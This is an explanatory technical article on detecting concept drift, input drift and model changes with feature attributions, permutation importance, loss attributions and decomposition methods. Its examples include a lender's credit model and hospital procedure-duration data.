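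Permutation importance can detect the reversal if the outcomes have not also reversed. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the true outcome is still 2x_1 + x_2. The old model makes no errors, and shuffling x_1 raises its average error to 2, so the importance is 2. The new model has an average error of 4, which shuffling reduces to 2. Its importance is therefore −2, a clear sign that the model uses x_1 in the wrong direction. If the true outcome had also changed to −2x_1 + x_2, the importance would still be 2. This is why the reversed effect of size did not show up in the experiment with coloured objects.

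A rule change can even leave every individual attribution unchanged. If retraining adds 10 points to every score, the average prediction also rises by 10, and each applicant's attributions stay the same. The lender would approve more people unless it also raised its cut-off.

### What attributions can and cannot reveal about a model

Signed attributions for individual applicants do not solve the problem in general, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) show in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They treat the use of an attribution as a test between two hypotheses, for example that a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score, or that it would lower it. They prove that for a large family of methods, such a test can do no better than random guessing.

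The theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. "Complete" here refers to the sum property of Shapley values, not to what Caraker and colleagues mean by the word. "Linear" means that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The model itself need not be linear, but it must come from a class rich enough to include functions with several bends, such as neural networks.

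A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a model adds up a separate function for each feature, and the reference data contain five equally common incomes. Here are two possible functions for income:

| Income (thousands) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points under model A | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Points under model B | 40 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

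For an applicant who earns 40 thousand, income contributes 60 − 50 = +10 under both models. But a raise to 50 thousand adds 10 points under model A and subtracts 10 under model B. Because the attribution is the same, any test based on it has the same probability p of returning "a raise would help" for both models. The test is therefore right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B, no better than a weighted coin flip that ignores the model.

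The general proof uses the same freedom. The attribution fixes the difference between the function's value at the applicant's income and its average over the reference data, but leaves open whether the function is rising or falling at that income. A counterexample can therefore use either direction near the applicant, with the function adjusted elsewhere in the reference data to restore the average.

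The two models also have the same importance for income, because the distances from 50 average 12 in both. If the lender replaced model A with model B, the ranking and the attribution for someone earning 40 thousand would stay the same, but the scores would differ by 12 points on average.

This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist in a rich class, not that most deployed models are misleading. It does not cover a class that contains only linear models, where an attribution of b_j(x_j − m_j) reveals the coefficient for any applicant who is not exactly average on that feature. If the lender requires the score never to fall as income rises, the direction of income's effect is known in advance. Attributions for many applicants also contain more information than the attribution for one. In this example, plotting them against income would reproduce each function's entire shape and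 distinguish the two models. However, Bilodeau and colleagues report that the problem arises for neural networks on real data.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that simply running the model many times can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. To find out whether a raise would help, the lender can enter an income of 50 thousand and see whether the score goes up. This works because the lender has a specific question. The paper's two examples of such questions are how income affects a predicted probability of default and whether an image model relies on a watermark.

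Other researchers disagree about what the theorem means. Caraker and colleagues summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but this is wrong, since SHAP has both properties. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on neural networks that attribute predictions to groups of features, calls the theorem unsurprising because a linear summary obviously cannot capture a highly non-linear model. That is a fair description of the cause, but models A and B have only three straight segments each, and the practical risk is that someone might read +10 as a reason to expect a benefit from a higher income.

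*Sum-of-Parts* argues that when features are correlated, attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions, and it proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead. In the earlier example, the lender could group declared income with bank deposits. The group's importance would be 0.80 before and after retraining, so the lender would not be alarmed by a change that hardly affected anyone. But it also would not see that the new model had stopped using income. To find that out, it would have to run both versions on applicants whose income and deposits differ.

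## Can a ranking reveal that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed?

Suppose the lender has not retrained its model and the same kinds of people are still applying. But interest rates have risen, and people on middle incomes who used to repay now default. This is pure concept drift, in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X) and f stay the same. The model now gives many applicants the wrong score. Ranking features by their effect on the model's predictions cannot reveal this, but ranking them by their effect on its errors sometimes can.

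### Predictions and errors

The true outcome isn't used to calculate a prediction's attributions, so under pure concept drift an applicant gets the same attributions as before, and the ranking changes by no more than sampling error. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation shift detector can't pick up this drift either.

A model computes f = x_1 + x_2, where the features are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. At first the true outcome is also x_1 + x_2, so the model is always right. Then the true outcome changes to −x_1 + x_2. Someone whose features are both 1 used to have an outcome of 2 and now has an outcome of 0, but the model still predicts 2. The attributions are x_1 and x_2 in both periods, so the two features remain tied in the ranking.

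Permutation importance does use the outcome. Here it is with squared error instead of absolute error:

| | Average squared error | Error with x_1 shuffled | Error with x_2 shuffled | Importance of x_1 | Importance of x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0 | 2 | 2 | +2 | +2 |
| After the change | 4 | 2 | 6 | −2 | +2 |

After the change, the model predicts more accurately when a person's x_1 is replaced with someone else's. Its error on the real data is 2x_1, whose square averages 4. With another person's value x̃_1, the error is x̃_1 + x_1, whose square averages 2.

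A negative importance means that a feature's effect in the model has the opposite direction to its effect in the world, but it does not show which of the two changed. The importance also became negative in the earlier example, where a coefficient changed sign after retraining but the outcomes stayed the same. The lender has to check its own records to see whether anyone altered f. If it retrains on the new outcomes, the model becomes −x_1 + x_2 and both permutation importances return to +2. The ranking by mean absolute attribution would have shown a tie throughout.

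More generally, suppose the model's coefficient on a feature is b and the true coefficient is c. If the features are independent, then under squared error

permutation importance = 2bc × variance of the feature

So if the true effect of x_1 had only halved, its importance would have fallen from 2 to 1.

Some concept drift leaves these importances unchanged. Suppose a recession raises everyone's outcome by 5, so that Y = x_1 + x_2 + 5. The average squared error rises from 0 to 25, but shuffling either feature still adds 2. A team that monitored only the importances, and not the overall error, would miss the change.

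### The hospital experiment

Overall error can also miss what a breakdown by feature reveals. *Explainable AI for Trees* uses Shapley values to explain a model's loss (its error on a single case) instead of its prediction. The calculation is the same except that v(S) becomes the average loss when the model knows only the features in S. A negative attribution means the feature made the prediction more accurate. In the example above, x_1 lowers the average loss by 2 at first and raises it by 2 after the change, while x_2 lowers it by 2 in both periods.

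The researchers tested this on 147,000 hospital procedures from June 2012 to May 2016. The model used 2,185 features, including diagnoses, procedure types and location, to predict how long a patient would spend in the operating room. They trained gradient-boosted trees on the first year of data, then simulated three years of deployment. For the whole period, they plotted the overall squared error and the loss attributions of individual features. They report three problems:

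- **Swapped rooms.** Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, to imitate a common kind of software bug. The overall error gave no sign of it. The loss attribution for room 6 changed clearly at the moment of the swap.
- **General anaesthesia.** The loss attribution for this feature spiked soon after deployment began. The cause was a temporary configuration problem in the medical records system that nobody had noticed before.
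- **Atrial fibrillation.** This feature, which records a heart rhythm disorder, at first made predictions more accurate. It gradually became less useful and ended up making them worse (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹). New technology and staffing had changed how long a common treatment for the disorder took.

The atrial fibrillation case is concept drift, because patients with the same recorded features as before spent a different amount of time in the room. That change alone would not have affected the attributions of the model's predictions. The room swap looks similar in the data, because "room 6" now predicts a different duration, but the cause was a change in the records, not in the operating rooms. The right response to the swap would be to fix the data pipeline, whereas the atrial fibrillation drift calls for retraining the model.

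The experiment compares loss attributions only with the overall error, not with a check on the inputs, which might also have caught the room swap if the two rooms hosted different kinds of procedure. The paper also does not report how often the charts would raise false alarms. With 2,185 features and a 5% false alarm rate for each, a team would have about 109 false alarms to investigate. The atrial fibrillation trend is strong enough to remain statistically significant after a correction for that many tests.

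The hospital model never changed after its first year of training, so the charts detected a change in the data. In the atrial fibrillation case, they could do so only because they used the true durations. Mougan and colleagues nevertheless credit this work as the first to use explanations "to detect changes in the model".

### How much of the error comes from each kind of drift?

Input drift can also change importances computed from errors. In the formula above, importance is proportional to the feature's variance. Suppose the model is f = 2x_1 + x_2 and the true outcome equals f in both periods. If both features have a standard deviation of 1, their permutation importances are 8 and 2. If the standard deviations become 0.6 and 1.5, the importances become 2.9 and 4.5. The ranking reverses even though the model makes no errors in either period.

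When the features are independent, a change in spread cannot make an importance negative, so a change of sign is better evidence of concept drift than a reordering. But if the features are correlated, the sign can also change without concept drift. Suppose the model uses only declared income, f = x_1, but repayment depends only on bank deposits, Y = x_2. If both features have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the importance of income is 2ρ, which becomes negative if the correlation falls from 0.99 to −0.1.

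Edakunni and colleagues approach the problem from the other end, by dividing the change in the model's error rate between the two kinds of drift. They start from the toy example with three yes-or-no features, in which concept drift alone raises the error rate from 0 to 0.75, and also make the inputs that the model now gets wrong more common. The division needs four error rates:

| | Old relation, P(Y given X) | New relation, P(Y given X) |
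|---|---|---|
| Old inputs, P(X) | 0 | 0.75 |
| New inputs, P(X) | 0 | 0.78 |

If the relation changes first, it adds 0.75 to the error rate, and the new inputs add another 0.03. If the inputs change first, they add nothing, because the model is still right about everyone. The new relation then adds 0.78. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives 0.765 for concept drift and 0.015 for input drift. Neither number depends on any feature's importance to the model.

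With real data, the lender can measure only the first and last of these error rates directly. It has to estimate the other two, for example by asking how last year's applicants would have repaid under this year's conditions. Edakunni and colleagues do this by sorting each feature's values into bins and counting how often each combination of bins and outcomes occurs. With 20 features and five bins each, there are about 95 trillion combinations of bins, so almost all would be empty. To divide input drift among the features, they also assume that the features are independent.

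Edakunni and colleagues' tests on synthetic data show how much these approximations matter. When they changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in four datasets, the method attributed most of the change to concept drift in all four. But when they changed only the inputs, the method still attributed more of the change to concept drift than to the altered feature in two of the four datasets (−0.08 against 0.01 in one, −0.07 against −0.03 in the other). They explain the non-zero values by noise in the outcomes, but a lender's outcomes would be noisy too.

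On a real dataset of electricity prices, the method estimated that concept drift had raised the error rate by 0.05, while changes in two inputs had each lowered it by about 0.06. Nobody knows how much each change actually contributed in these data, but if the estimates are right, favourable input drift can hide concept drift from a team that monitors only the total error.

### Which features have a different effect?

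The split shows how much concept drift has cost, but not which relations have changed. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, address this with a method called SGShift, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It keeps the old model h and looks for a small correction that makes it fit the new outcomes:

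expected new outcome = h(x) + δ_1 x_1 + … + δ_d x_d

(For yes-or-no outcomes, the correction applies to the log odds.) The method works as follows:

1. Run the old model on new cases with known outcomes.
2. Find the values of δ that minimise the average loss plus a penalty, λ(|δ_1| + … + |δ_d|). This penalty makes many of the δ's exactly zero.
3. Report the features whose δ is not zero. To rank them, vary λ and see which features remain under the heaviest penalties.

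In the running example, the old model is x_1 + x_2 and the new outcome is −x_1 + x_2, so the correction is −2x_1. SGShift would name x_1, and would also show that its effect had moved downwards. (The penalty would shrink the estimate slightly towards zero.)

Lyu and colleagues see two problems with the more obvious approach of training a second model on the new data and studying how its predictions differ from the first model's. They argue that this combines the errors of both models, and that there may be too few new cases to train the second one well.

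The correction can also pick up mistakes that the old model has always made. A variant, SGShift-A, therefore fits two corrections together, one shared by the old and new data and one for the new data only. The shared correction has a lighter penalty, so it tends to capture the long-standing mistakes. Another variant, SGShift-K, gives every feature a "knockoff", a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. SGShift-K selects a feature only if it does sufficiently better than its copy, which limits the share of false discoveries if the method's assumptions hold.

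Lyu and colleagues tested all three versions on medical data in which they had changed the effects of randomly chosen features. One comparison method resembles what a monitoring team might do after retraining. It trains separate models on the old and new data, computes Shapley values for both, and ranks the features by how much these values differ. The table gives each method's AUC, which here is the chance that a feature whose effect changed ranks above one whose effect did not. The results are from tests where the model was a different type from the one that generated the outcomes.

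| Data | Features changed | Difference in Shapley values | SGShift | SGShift-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmissions | Few | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| COVID-19 hospitalisations | Few | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Hospital expenses | Few | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Diabetes readmissions | Over 60% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| COVID-19 hospitalisations | Over 60% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Hospital expenses | Over 60% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

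The attributions of retrained models contain information about concept drift, since all their AUCs are above 0.5, but they are much less reliable than SGShift-K. The basic version of SGShift did slightly worse than the Shapley comparison on the COVID-19 data when most features had changed. The methods compared did not include loss attributions.

On real COVID-19 data, SGShift-K compared hospitalisations before and after the Omicron variant appeared. Respiratory failure was the top feature for every type of model. Its correction was negative, meaning it had become a weaker sign of hospitalisation. This fits clinical evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease than the previous variant. Lyu and colleagues also found 87 cases in which an income model trained in one US state did worse in another. In every case, a correction that used fewer than half the features recovered 90% of the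 lost performance, and many corrections used fewer than 5% of the features.

A small correction that repairs the predictions may not match what changed in the world, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the effect of income has changed and bank deposits have a correlation of 0.99 with income, a correction to either would work almost equally well.

Input drift can also produce a correction if the old model has the wrong shape. Suppose the outcome always equals x², and x was originally normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The best straight-line model is then the constant 1. If the mean of x moves to 3, the best linear correction has a slope of 6, and SGShift would report x even though the relation between x and the outcome had not changed. SGShift-A would not fully solve this, because no single straight line fits both periods.

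Lyu and colleagues checked for input drift in their medical data by reweighting the old cases to resemble the new ones. This recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, so they concluded that input drift alone could not explain the loss. But they also write that the reweighting probably worked badly because there were too few cases, which makes their conclusion less certain.

### Tracing drift to its causes

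One change can affect many variables. Suppose that an advertising campaign brings in more self-employed people, whose incomes vary more, and that income affects repayment. The distributions of employment type, income and repayment will all change, but the campaign directly changes only employment type.

In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) describe a general way to explain drift by training a model to predict when each case occurred, then applying ordinary explanation methods to that model. They use "concept drift" for any change in the data. If the model can predict time from the data, the data have changed, and the features that help it do so show where. However, this method may still flag income as well as employment type.

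Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, extend the idea by adding time to a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

1. Record the time of each case as an extra variable.
2. Run a causal discovery algorithm, which infers the arrows from patterns of dependence in the data.
3. Find the variables with an arrow directly from time. These are the ones that changed directly.
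4. Find the other causes of those variables, which anyone trying to reverse the drift would have to take into account.

In the advertising example, the only arrow from time should lead to employment type. If interest rates had risen instead and the lender had not recorded them, an arrow would lead directly from time to repayment. That would be concept drift, because applicants with the same features would now repay at a different rate. The monitored model f does not appear in the graph, so the method describes changes in the world, not in the model.

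Komnick and colleagues tested this on data generated from known causal graphs, with ten runs for each of four scenarios. The discovery algorithm was poor at recovering the graphs, finding only 19 of 38 arrows correctly in census data and 8 of 26 in data on school students. But it was much better at finding what had changed. When women became more likely to work in science and technology, it correctly linked time to occupation in nine of the ten runs. When girls joined a school support programme, it linked time to school support in all ten. In a scenario with inflation, it found all three affected variables in eight runs and missed one in the other two.

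These scenarios all made some values more common, which is fairly easy to detect. The method could miss the reversal in the running example, because −x_1 + x_2 has the same distribution as x_1 + x_2 if the features are normally distributed. The algorithm that Komnick and colleagues used removes the link between two variables if they are independent, so it would find no relation between time and the outcome. Their theory excludes such cases by assuming that effects don't cancel exactly. SGShift would easily detect the reversal, because it compares the model's predictions with the outcomes directly.

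### Late and missing outcomes

The hospital learns a procedure's duration the same day, but the lender may have to wait years for its outcomes. None of these methods can detect a change in repayment before it shows up in those outcomes. Khan and Sadaoui list the need for labelled data as a drawback of drift detectors that monitor a model's errors.

Using whichever outcomes are already available can create a false alarm. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 three-year loans in March, and 50 borrowers default in the first year. If nobody repays early, those 50 are the only loans with a final outcome after a year, so an analyst who included only finished loans would see a default rate of 100%. Comparing loans at the same age is safer, for example by using the share of each month's borrowers who miss a payment within six months. This gives an earlier warning, but early missed payments may not have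 the same causes as eventual defaults.

The lender also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, no matter how long it waits. Let f = 2x_1 + x_2 again, with each feature independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and suppose the model is always right. Over all applicants, the permutation importances are 8 and 2. But if the lender approves only people with positive scores, everyone it approves has x_1 = +1. Selection alone then reverses the ranking, because shuffling x_1 among the approved applicants changes nothing and its importance drops to 0, while that of x_2 stays at 2.

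The lender also can't see concept drift among the applicants it rejects. If people with x_1 = −1 became just as likely to repay as everyone else, the lender would keep rejecting them and its repayment data would not change. To find out, it would have to approve a small random share of the people it normally rejects, and accept that some of them will default. This sample might not need to be very large. In Lyu and colleagues' simulations with hospital expenses, SGShift-K found over half of the changed features with 100 new cases and over 85% with 500, at a false positive rate of 5%.

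## How can the effect of new inputs be separated from the effect of a new model?

Suppose a lender retrained its model in February and also attracted different applicants, and in March income overtook repayment history in the feature-importance ranking. The lender cannot tell which change was responsible by comparing the January and March rankings. But if it kept the old model and applications, it can also run the old model on the new applications and the new model on the old ones.

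### Four rankings instead of two

This crossed comparison uses the same attribution method to compute importance for each version of the model on each dataset. In the earlier example, f = 2x_1 + x_2, a change in spread reversed the ranking. Now retraining also changes the coefficients to 1.5 and 1.2. Each dataset serves as its own reference, but the old reference data would give the same results because the means have not moved.

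| Model (coefficients) | Data (deviations) | Importance of x_1 | Importance of x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (2, 1) | Old (1, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Old (2, 1) | New (0.6, 1.5) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| New (1.5, 1.2) | Old (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| New (1.5, 1.2) | New (0.6, 1.5) | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A monitoring dashboard would show only the top and bottom rows. The middle rows show that the old model already ranks x_2 first on the new data, while the new model still ranks x_1 first on the old data. The change in inputs therefore caused the reversal. Retraining did change the rule, however, since an applicant with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 1 now scores 2.7 instead of 3.

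Sometimes the ranking reverses only when both the inputs and the model change. If the new deviations were 0.8 and 1.1, the old model would give importances of 1.6 and 1.1 on the new data, with x_1 still first. The new model also ranks x_1 first on the old data. Only the new model on the new data would put x_2 ahead, by 1.32 to 1.2. It would then be wrong to name either change alone as the cause.

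### How much did each change contribute?

In the table, the importance of x_1 falls by 1.1 and that of x_2 rises by 0.8. The lender can divide these totals by averaging over the two orders of replacement, as in the earlier split of the error rate:

| Order of replacement | x_1, from inputs | x_1, from model | x_2, from inputs | x_2, from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs first | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
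| Model first | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Average | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.55 | +0.25 |

The two effects add up to the right total in either order, but retraining accounts for 27% of the fall in x_1 if the inputs change first and 45% if the model changes first. An engineer who wanted to play down the retraining could therefore choose to change the inputs first.

The orders differ because the changes interact. The coefficient of x_1 fell by 0.5 and its deviation by 0.4, and a smaller coefficient costs less importance when the feature also varies less. The interaction is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and averaging the two orders gives half of it to each change. For a linear model, the average is the same as

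change in importance = average |b| × change in deviation + average deviation × change in |b|

For x_1 this gives 1.75 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × (−0.5), or −0.7 from the inputs and −0.4 from the model.

Social scientists have used this kind of split for decades. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa asked how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their different age structures, and how much from different death rates at each age. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca independently used regression to divide wage gaps in a similar way. Many researchers now use the joint name "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition", but Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) warn in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that it can mislead, because Kitagawa's method and the Oaxaca-Blinder method coincide only when the outcome is yes-or-no, the features are categorical and the regression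 is linear.

Kitagawa's basic formula uses averages, like the one above. She also proposed a version that lists the interaction separately. For x_1, this version would give −0.8 from the inputs, −0.5 from the model and +0.2 from their interaction. The original Oaxaca-Blinder method instead uses only one order, which assigns the whole interaction to one of the two factors, as *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out.

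The lender can run either model on any saved application, so it can calculate all four rows of the table directly. An economist studying wages, by contrast, has to estimate what women would earn if employers paid them as they pay men.

### When the average hides the answer

The order of replacement can change the sign of a contribution as well as its size. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) divided the gap between men's and women's death rates in intensive care into a part due to the patients' measurements on admission and a part due to how those measurements relate to death. They did this for 139 subsets of the patients, some of them overlapping, using each sex in turn as the reference group.

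When the reference group was switched, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 of the subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tabular data. Most of these reversals could have been noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were significant at the 5% level. In one subset, patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the men's measurements put them at 2.1 percentage points higher risk when women were the reference group. With men as the reference, the measurements appeared to put them at 0.7 points lower risk, but this estimate was not distinguishable from zero.

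Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both orders, because an average of two opposite effects can conceal them. A linear importance ranking avoids this problem, since a narrower spread lowers a feature's importance whatever its coefficient. A model with branches does not. Recall the model that scores applicants with a credit file on repayment history and everyone else on income. Suppose a bug swaps the two branches just as the share of applicants with a file falls from 80% to 20%:

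| | Old applicants | New applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on repayment history, old model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reliance on repayment history, new model | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The new applicants lower the old model's reliance on repayment history by 0.6 and raise the new model's by 0.6. The inputs' average contribution is therefore zero, and so is the model's. The ranking is also unchanged, so no alarm would go off, even though the bug has changed how the lender scores almost everyone.

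If the reference data or the software also changed, the lender can treat each as another item to replace. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same procedure for bank forecasts, where analysts replace one input after another and record how the forecast moves. With three changes, the lender would need eight runs to cover all combinations and would average over the six possible orders of replacement. With four changes, it would need 16 runs and would average over 24 orders.

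### Subtracting attributions applicant by applicant

The crossed comparison still relies on averages of absolute attributions, so it cannot detect a coefficient that changes from +2 to −2. Subtracting the two versions' attributions for the same applicant can. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, define the change in feature j's attribution as

Δφ_j(x) = φ_j(x) under the new model − φ_j(x) under the old model

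In a linear model with fixed reference data, Δφ_j is the change in the coefficient times (x_j − m_j). If the coefficient goes from +2 to −2 and the feature's mean absolute deviation is 1, the average size of Δφ_j is 4.

Hemmat and Fatemi use a simple attribution called occlusion, which replaces one feature with a typical value from the training data and records how far the model's score falls. They applied it to five types of model on three small public datasets, with three pairs of settings for each type, which makes 45 comparisons. They then calculated several measures, including:

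- the total size of the attribution changes, |Δφ_1| + … + |Δφ_d|, averaged over the test cases
- the overlap between the two versions' ten most important features
- the coupling, which is the correlation across cases between the size of the attribution changes and the size of the change in the model's output
- the conservation error, which is the average gap between the sum of the Δφ_j and the change in output.

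Changing the kernel of a support vector machine (the function it uses to compare cases) on breast cancer data gave a coupling of 0.998. In five comparisons where the change was minor, such as a different search algorithm for a nearest-neighbour model, the top ten features were identical and the conservation error was zero. The conservation error could also reveal a change that doesn't appear in the attributions. For example, if retraining added 10 points to every score, the error would be 10.

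The coupling is of limited use because some correlation is built in. Under occlusion, the change in the model's output for a case is part of every feature's Δφ_j for that case. A correlation also doesn't measure how large the changes are. Hemmat and Fatemi list one comparison on wine data, with a coupling of 0.956, among the "large structural changes", even though it changed a setting they call cosmetic.

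The sizes of the attribution changes are also hard to compare between types of model. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models had the largest average changes, at 36.2 and 19.4, against 2.2 to 9.3 for the others. But the paper scored these two types in log odds and the others by their own decision functions. Log odds become extreme when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. With the paper's small constant to avoid dividing by zero, a forest of 100 trees scores 20.7 when all the trees agree and 4.6 when only 99 do. Some of the large changes may therefore reflect tiny differences in probability.

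Hemmat and Fatemi offer rules of thumb for deciding which updates are safe. They classify an update as risky if the attributions change substantially and the coupling is below 0.2, but they do not test whether such updates cause harm. The lender changed its training data in February, but none of the 45 comparisons does this, and all of them use one split of the data and one random seed. The results therefore cannot show how large Δφ would be after routine retraining.

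### Comparing outputs on a probe set

The lender can test for a rule change more directly, without attributions, by keeping a probe set, a fixed set of past applications with the scores they received, and running it through the live system again. If the model's calculations are deterministic, a frozen model should reproduce every score, so any difference means that something in the system has changed, even if nobody recorded a new release.

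It helps to save each application both as the customer submitted it and as the model received it. If the submitted version now gets a different score but the processed version does not, the code that prepares the data caused the change. For example, that code may have started converting incomes into a different currency.

The average gap between scores is the expected discrepancy, but it doesn't show who is affected. An average gap of 0.1 points could mean a gap of 0.1 for every applicant or a gap of 10 for one applicant in a hundred. The lender should also count how many decisions would change and look at the applicants with the largest gaps.

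The order of applicants can matter as well. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studies updates that add information available for only some patients, and counts how many pairs of patients swap places. Some pairs swap even though neither patient has the new information. With linear models, this can happen only if the update changed the weights on the original features.

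The lender could cause the same effect by adding bank transactions for customers who agree to share them. Suppose the old score is 2x_1 + x_2, and the transactions contain much of the same information as x_1, so retraining lowers the coefficient of x_1 to 1. A customer with x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0 used to score 2 and rank above a customer with x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1.5, who scored 1.5. After retraining, the first customer scores 1 and the second still scores 1.5, so their order is reversed even though neither shared any transactions.

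If 1,000 randomly chosen past applicants all get the same scores as before, the lender can be 95% confident that the change affects fewer than 0.3% of that population. But the two versions may still score new kinds of applicant differently, as in the earlier example of declared income and bank deposits. The lender could add artificial applicants whose income and deposits are far apart, but only if it thought to test that combination.

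### How much would ordinary retraining change?

Retraining on the old data with different seeds can show how much the scores normally differ and whether a swap could have happened without new data. The lender can retrain the model, say, 20 times and compare each retrained model with the original on the probe set. If only the seed had changed, there would be about a 1 in 21 chance that February's model differed from the original more than all 20 retrained models did.

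The comparison should use the same measure whose change prompted the investigation, because stability on one measure doesn't guarantee stability on another. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, the linear model had the most stable full ranking, but the tree ensembles had the most stable top five. The ensembles' average top-five overlap between seeds was 0.76 to 0.80, compared with 0.38 for a basic neural network.

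If the alarm concerns a particular pair of features, the lender should measure how often that pair swaps places. Caraker and colleagues did this with 50 models trained on breast cancer data. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped in 48% of cases, while two others with a correlation of 0.99 swapped in 28%. Correlation alone was therefore a poor guide to how often each pair would swap.

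*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* varies the training seed and the attribution software's seed independently to separate the disagreement caused by retraining from the disagreement caused by the software. Retraining generally caused more of the disagreement on smaller datasets, and the software caused more on larger ones.

Changing only the seed keeps the training data fixed, so it understates the variation to expect from a new sample of the same kind of applicant. An ordinary linear regression, for example, has no seed and returns the same coefficients every time it is trained on the same data. The lender can also resample the old data with replacement before each training run, which imitates drawing a new sample. Even then, the test shows only whether February's change was unusual, and routine retraining can still change the decision for a particular applicant.

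### Reweighting old data to resemble new

To measure the effect of new inputs on mean absolute attributions, the lender can simply run the old model on the new applicants. Permutation importance and error rates are harder because the new applicants' outcomes also reflect any concept drift. The lender can instead give more weight to old applicants who resemble the new ones:

weight of x = how common x is in the new data / how common x is in the old data

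Suppose the model wrongly predicts repayment for 10% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones. The share of self-employed applicants then rises from 20% to 60%, so each self-employed applicant in the old data gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each salaried one a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The error rate on the old data is 14% before reweighting and 22% afterwards. If the error rate among the new applicants is 28%, the new mix explains 8 of the 14 additional percentage points. The remaining 6 suggest concept drift, such as a rise in the error rate for self-employed applicants to 40%.

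With many features, the lender can't count every combination, so it trains a classifier to tell old applicants from new ones and calculates the weights from the classifier's probabilities. The weights become unreliable if they are very uneven. A common check is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

With 1,000 old applicants, the weights above give an effective sample size of 500. If only 2% of the old applicants had been self-employed, each of those 20 people would get a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would fall to 55. A main drawback of reweighting, according to *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022), is that a few people receive very large weights when a group is common in the new data but rare in the old.

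The problem gets worse with more features, as *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) discusses. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and each one's mean moves by half a standard deviation, a change that would not look dramatic on a dashboard. With d features, the effective sample size is e^(−d/4) times the original. For 10,000 old applicants, that is about 7,800 with one feature, 820 with ten and 67 with twenty.

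### When the two periods barely overlap

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid very large weights by comparing the two periods on the kinds of case that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are how common x is in the old and new data, their shared population has

s(x) proportional to p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The change in error then has three parts: moving from the old population to the shared one, changing the relation between inputs and outcomes within the shared population, and moving from the shared population to the new one. In the example above, 36% of the shared population is self-employed. Its error rate is 17.2% under the old relation and 20.8% under the new one. The three parts are therefore 3.2, 3.6 and 7.2 points, and concept drift accounts for 3.6 points instead of 6. The figure is lower because concept drift affects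 only self-employed people, who make up less of the shared population than of the new one.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data with a model that predicts employment. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, the method attributed most of the loss in accuracy to people who were rare or absent in training. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely overrepresented young people, the method attributed the loss to cases that the data included, and reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

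In a third test, a model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Input drift in an unrecorded feature can therefore look like concept drift.

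If the periods barely overlap, the shared population includes few of the people the lender now serves, and the method provides little evidence about whether the relation has changed for the rest. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that assuming good overlap becomes very restrictive as the number of features grows, so a lender with hundreds of features is likely to have this problem.

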